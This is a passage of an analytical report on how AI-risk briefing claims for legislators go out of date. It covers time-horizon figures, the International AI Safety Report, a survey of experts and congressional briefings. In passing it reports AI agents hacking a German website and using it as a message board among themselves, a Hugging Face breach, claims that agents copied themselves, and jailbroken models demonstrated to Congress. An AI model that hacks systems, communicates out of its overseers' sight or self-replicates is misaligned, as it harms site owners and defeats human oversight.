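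In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that these charts mislead people about ordinary work because AI handles much shorter tasks inside real companies than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports the claim about shorter tasks. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far below the 12 hours METR reports at about the same success rate.

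OpenAI's figures give less support to the second half. In March its agents succeeded at 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they succeeded at 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. On that rough comparison, the length of task they could complete at a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam found much slower growth for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, so both findings could be right.

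Three to seven months is therefore a reasonable range for the doubling time on benchmark tasks, with four months as a convenient middle value. By December, "12 hours" was probably several times too low for the best benchmark results, but it was too high for what OpenAI's agents could reliably do for its researchers. A volunteer who gives the number without explaining what it measures could mislead an aide in either direction.

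Specialists have trouble keeping up too. On 14 January Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By 5 March she thought this was much too conservative. She told her readers so, whereas a printed sheet can't be updated once it has been handed out.

### How medical reviews age

Medicine has a better record of measuring how long its summaries last. In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews of medical treatments. They defined in advance the signals that a review needed updating, such as a large change in the estimated benefit or new evidence of serious harm. Half of the reviews went about five and a half years or longer without such a signal, but 23 per cent had one within two years, and 7 per cent had one before publication.

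Ten claims chosen from one campaigner's documents can't produce a comparable average, and a medical review is done much more carefully than a handout. The comparison is still useful in two ways. Some summaries are out of date on the day they appear, as Amodei's estimate was, because the evidence is older than the publication. Medical evidence also usually changes when a new trial finishes, which takes years, while AI companies release new models every few months. A review schedule that suits medicine would be far too slow for capability figures, though it might suit an explanation of how developers train models.

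A campaign could easily copy Shojania and colleagues' method by writing down, beside each claim, what would make it misleading. For the claim about federal requirements, that would be a new law, and for the 12-hour figure, it might be a credible measurement twice as high. Someone could then check old handouts against these conditions to find out which kinds of claim become misleading soonest.

### What would help

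The easiest remedy is to date each claim. "In September 2025 Amodei put the chance at 25 per cent" will always be true, whereas "Amodei estimates" becomes false if he changes his mind. Torres dates most of the polls and test reports, but not the claims in the opening summary, which busy readers are most likely to see. Relative dates also need a stated starting point. The cheat sheet says that companies expect human-level AI in "2–3 years", and someone reading it in December will count from December instead of from when the claim was written.

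Readers cannot tell from a date whether something newer exists, so someone has to check. If Torres had written "in 2023 Amodei said 10 to 25 per cent", the sentence would have been true but misleading in April 2026, because Amodei had since given another figure.

A briefing sheet can avoid this problem by leaving out figures its argument doesn't need. "AI systems are completing longer and longer software tasks" would have served a congressional office as well as the 12-hour figure, and a volunteer who wants the latest number can check METR's online tracker before the meeting. But vague claims are harder to check and easier to exaggerate. Numbers also matter when a legislator is comparing options. An aide deciding whether to support a federal power to block dangerous systems would benefit from knowing that 80 per cent of 1,690 adults favoured one in June 2026, according to Verasight's *Americans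 want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). That figure is newer than Torres's polls and closer to what Congress is considering.

Every page of the handout is marked "Last updated: April 2026", but none has a date for the next review. By the formula, someone must replace a capability figure every three to seven months, before it is one doubling time old, to keep it from being wrong by more than a factor of two. Claims about bills need checking before every meeting, and the explanation of training perhaps once a year. Somebody has to do this work, and volunteers leave. A review date also won't correct the copies already in congressional offices, which may still be there when the new Congress begins in January.

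ControlAI's advice to keep 80 per cent of a pitch fixed is partly useful. García Martínez also advises against building core arguments on passing events, though she thinks advisers should have answers ready when someone raises them. The advice is meant to improve a pitch, not keep it accurate, and fixing 80 per cent of the claims helps only if they stay true. If they include the 10 per cent floor, advisers will repeat the mistake in every meeting.

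Avoiding short-lived context also has a drawback. A volunteer who left out the Hugging Face breach to keep the pitch stable would have missed the incident aides were most likely to ask about in the autumn. It would be better to put the lasting explanation in the handout and the current bills, incidents and measurements on a separate dated page that volunteers reprint before each meeting. Someone who follows the research should check both against the original sources. Volunteers could do some of the checking themselves, since it takes only a few minutes to open García Martínez's article and find that the 140 briefings were in Britain.

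## The International AI Safety Report as expert-led explanation

The International AI Safety Report is a clear example of expert-led explanation, because the researchers who write it also decide its final wording. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. A volunteer who wants to check a briefing sheet against a single source could start with this report.

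### Who writes it and who comments

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for the Safety Report. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it, and the UK AI Security Institute runs the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. A team of just over 30 people drafts the text. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a fuller draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and colleagues write that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the panel. Their list of countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

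Governments comment through these nominees but have no veto. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The panel meets at least twice to discuss drafts, and the chair seeks consensus but makes the final decision. Nominees who still disagree can ask for their view to appear in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government said these rules drew on bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments have more power because they approve the summaries line by line.

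The contributors disagree with one another about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the sceptical AI Snake Oil, are both senior advisers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2026 edition. The companies could therefore comment on a text about their own products, although the writers decide which comments to accept.

The International AI Safety Report is a synthesis of published research, for which its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. A campaigner who introduces a sentence from the report with "Bengio says" or "30 governments agree" is therefore misattributing it.

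The Safety Report also makes no specific policy recommendations, though some people who report on it have missed this. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* has the mistake in its title. Lewis Silkin's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a notice on the law firm's website, describes the first edition as a call for "urgent and adaptable action". The mistake is easy to make because Bengio and colleagues come close to giving advice when they write that several layers of safeguards work better than one. However, they do not tell any government to require them.

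### Editions and updates

| Publication | Date | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | First version, for the AI summit in Seoul |
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | Capabilities, risks and risk management |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Capabilities and what they mean for risks |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | Evidence published before December 2025 |

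Bengio explained why the report needed updates in his foreword to the first one, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). He wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes within months and sometimes weeks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer by the report's leaders, gives the example of models that reason step by step. These were a recent development when the first edition came out, and by October millions of people used them every day.

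The updates were quicker but could also confuse a newcomer. In October, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems succeeded half the time on some coding tasks that would take a person more than two hours. In February, they wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. The second time is shorter because it is for a higher success rate, and AI systems are more reliable on shorter tasks. A reader who missed this difference might conclude that AI had become worse at coding over the winter.

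The press release for the February edition added a third version. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, mentions tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours" but gives no success rate. All three statements can be true. But the bolder wording came from the experts' own side, before reporters were involved, as with university press releases on health.

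### Three findings that soon aged

Both coding figures were soon out of date. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the second edition, was about six times the October figure. If the half-hour figure doubled every four months, as other time horizons did, the true value was nearly three times as high by August.

The report's account of hacking was incomplete within about ten weeks. In February, Bengio and colleagues had described criminals using AI in real attacks and an AI agent that found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a competition. In April, Anthropic held back the public release of its Mythos Preview model because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The February findings were still true, but a legislator who had read only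 those would have underestimated the danger.

In their third finding, Bengio and colleagues wrote that what people knew about risks from future capabilities came from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Within three months there was evidence from outside the laboratory. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. The breach of Hugging Face followed in July. Both incidents made the evidence less theoretical, though neither disproved the statement that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control.

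The public did not hear about the German website until September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. More frequent updates could not have covered the incident before then, because the report is a synthesis of published evidence. No Key Update appears to have followed the February edition, so by December the newest evidence in the series was about a year old.

Some of the wording was designed to stay accurate over time. The February edition states that "at least 700 million" people used leading AI systems every week, which remains true if the number of users grows.

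### How it reaches readers

The 2026 edition has 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Few ministers will read that much, so it includes shorter summaries. One page lists the main developments since the previous edition, and a three-page executive summary covers capabilities, risks and safeguards. Each later section has its own updates, evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers.

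The panel is another route for the findings, since its members are expected to share and promote them in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on panel members. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, called himself a conduit to the country's AI experts. Australia's industry department names the Australian contributors on its pages about the 2026 edition and both Key Updates.

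Ministers use the Safety Report to support their own priorities. In the British foreword, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, writes that a shared understanding will build trust and help more people adopt AI. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asks for fair access to data and computing power, and calls global arrangements for managing AI risk immature. Bengio sounds more worried in his foreword than Narayan does. Someone who read only one of the three forewords would get a different idea of the report's contents depending on which one they read.

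Campaigners also find the report useful. ControlAI's García Martínez recommends it as a source on loss of control, and its standing with governments makes it more persuasive to a legislator than a campaign leaflet. But a careless campaigner can quote it selectively. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control, "but they are improving in relevant areas". A campaigner could accurately quote only the second half of that sentence, and a sceptic only the first.

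This evidence shows that the Safety Report reaches governments, but not whether legislators read it. One hint comes from April 2026, when members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a demonstration of how "jailbroken" AI models, with their safeguards bypassed, could help with a school shooting or a bombing. Axios reports that August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and that Andy Ogles of Tennessee said Congress was "light years behind".

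The executive summary had already stated in February that users could sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Either these members had not read that sentence, or it had affected them much less than the demonstration, which took a few minutes at a keyboard.

### What caution leaves out

The executive summary covers eight kinds of risk, from scams to loss of control, and does not rank them. The forecasts are just as broad, since progress by 2030 could slow down, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically. This breadth reflects the evidence honestly, but it gives little help to a legislative aide who has time to work on only one bill.

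Bengio and colleagues describe the aide's problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not say which mistake would be worse, because the answer depends partly on values.

Bengio gives clearer guidance when he speaks for himself. He told Transformer that developers' abilities were advancing much faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking as a researcher rather than as chair, he said that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. He also said that people paid too little attention to how AI could help companies build monopolies or politicians hold on to power.

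The International AI Safety Report does set some priorities through its choice of subjects. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition omits them to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues give the practical reason that a United Nations panel will cover the broader concerns. Someone who thinks present harms matter most could still object that a neutral report has moved them off the agenda.

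The report's caution has a purpose. If the report recommended a ban on superintelligence, China and Britain would probably not both nominate experts to it, and Hinton and Narayanan would be unlikely to both advise on it. Its neutrality makes the text hard to act on, but also lets a library researcher or a sceptical minister quote it without endorsing a campaign.

### AI experts who do not know the safety research

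The Safety Report records disagreement among experts but cannot measure how many are on each side. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to find the causes of this disagreement. Publicly, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it below 1 per cent.

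Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their knowledge of eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
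| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI that outdoes the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| People can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people control, and they tended to think that the risks are exaggerated and that AI could reliably be switched off. Others expected future systems to act more like independent agents with their own drives. Many people hold a mixture of these views. The first and third rows of the table add up to 120 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that others exaggerate it.

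The results on knowledge bear more directly on who counts as an expert. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It is basic to the argument that people could lose control of AI, yet 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of the term. Fifty-eight per cent had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.

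Many of these researchers are generalists on AI risk by this report's definition. In Collins and Evans's terms, they have contributory expertise in machine learning, but that does not give them even interactional expertise in AI safety. So when a campaigner introduces someone as "an AI expert", or a sceptic cites a famous programmer, this does not establish that the person knows the arguments about extinction.

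Field's abstract overstates the gap. It reports that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37 per cent knew a little about it or more. A generalist who copied the figure from the abstract would repeat an expert's mistake.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, though most did not recognise the term that covers this. Specialised vocabulary is a problem in every field, and about four in ten respondents had little or no familiarity with two standard machine learning terms, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields.

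Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Worry may also come before knowledge, since people who fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it.

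Field's own experiment is some evidence against his explanation. Each respondent read one of four short passages, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news story. None of the passages clearly changed people's opinions. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had some effect. However, the reading was short, at less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it.

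The sample limits what anyone can conclude. Only one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. There were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from the fellowship that funded the study. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### Hinton's briefing in the Capitol

Experts who speak in person can give the priorities and dates that a committee of 100 would disagree about. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of Congress to a private briefing. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it would be bipartisan and cover AI's "extraordinary dangers". *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. All three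 are known for taking the danger seriously. Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence earlier that month, so legislators could guess which conclusion he preferred.

After the meeting on 16 September, a reporter asked Hinton how long Congress had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he replied, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He said that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people did something, and he called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". The Safety Report, which Hinton advises, contains no such deadline and describes a slowdown in progress as plausible.

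Hinton has a better claim to attention than most speakers because he helped to invent the methods behind modern AI and left Google so that he could speak freely. But his expertise in neural networks does not help him predict how fast Congress can pass a law, and the deadline was his personal judgement. It is memorable but hard to check. If nothing terrible has happened by the autumn of 2027, sceptics will call it a false alarm, although Hinton was estimating how long people have to prepare, not when disaster will strike.

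The next day, a headline from the South Korean broadcaster SBS already blurred the distinction. *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) means roughly "without safeguards, probably loss of control within a year", which turns a deadline for legislation into a forecast of loss of control. The article itself is more careful and explains that control could be lost if Congress does not act within a year.

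SBS, relaying NBC, reports that Sanders invited both parties but that almost everyone who attended was a Democrat. The one Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana. He said afterwards that even a 1 per cent chance of AI endangering humanity would be worth taking seriously, and that he did not think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution. His argument for taking the risk seriously doesn't depend on Hinton's timetable being right.

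Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that only minutes were left to get meaningful control over agents that had begun to copy themselves. Neither SBS nor NDTV Profit mentions copying in its account of the Hugging Face breach. Warren may have heard about it from a speaker or misunderstood one. Nobody outside the room can tell, because this was a briefing and not a hearing. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that there was no transcript or sworn testimony, and that the public knows only what participants told reporters.

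Readers can check every footnote in the Safety Report. Legislators who attended the briefing could question Hinton directly, but afterward they had no text to compare with other sources.

### Briefings by the companies

Staff at AI companies know things about unreleased models that neither Bengio's writers nor Hinton can know. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on models that are good at hacking. OpenAI told Axios it had held several such briefings in Congress that week and one at the White House. Anthropic said it briefs congressional staff regularly. By contrast, the International AI Safety Report comes out once a year, with occasional updates.

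The companies also had something to gain, because both were working with federal agencies to give them access to the models. The people describing the danger were therefore also offering the tools to deal with it. The sessions touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale", a subject on which a developer's commercial interest may align with national security. The briefings may still have been accurate, but committee staff had few ways to check, and outside researchers had none because the sessions were classified.

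OpenAI's silence about the German website shows that a company can describe its newest model accurately and still choose when to mention an incident. Legislators who rely on a company's briefings are trusting its choice of what to disclose as well as its knowledge. An independent auditor who attended the briefings and had access to the same internal records could tell legislators whether the company had left out anything important.

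A committee can also invite people who disagree. On 16 April, members of a House Oversight subcommittee questioned AI executives, academics and policy specialists together, according to the news article *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

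Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because people need to know more about how the models work. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI policy group, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge. Crane got a direct answer and heard more than one view of what mattered. But the article includes no reasons for Atkinson's answer, and a legislator would need those to weigh it against Hinton's. The panellists it quotes are specialists in policy and law, so they may themselves have been generalists on the question of extinction.
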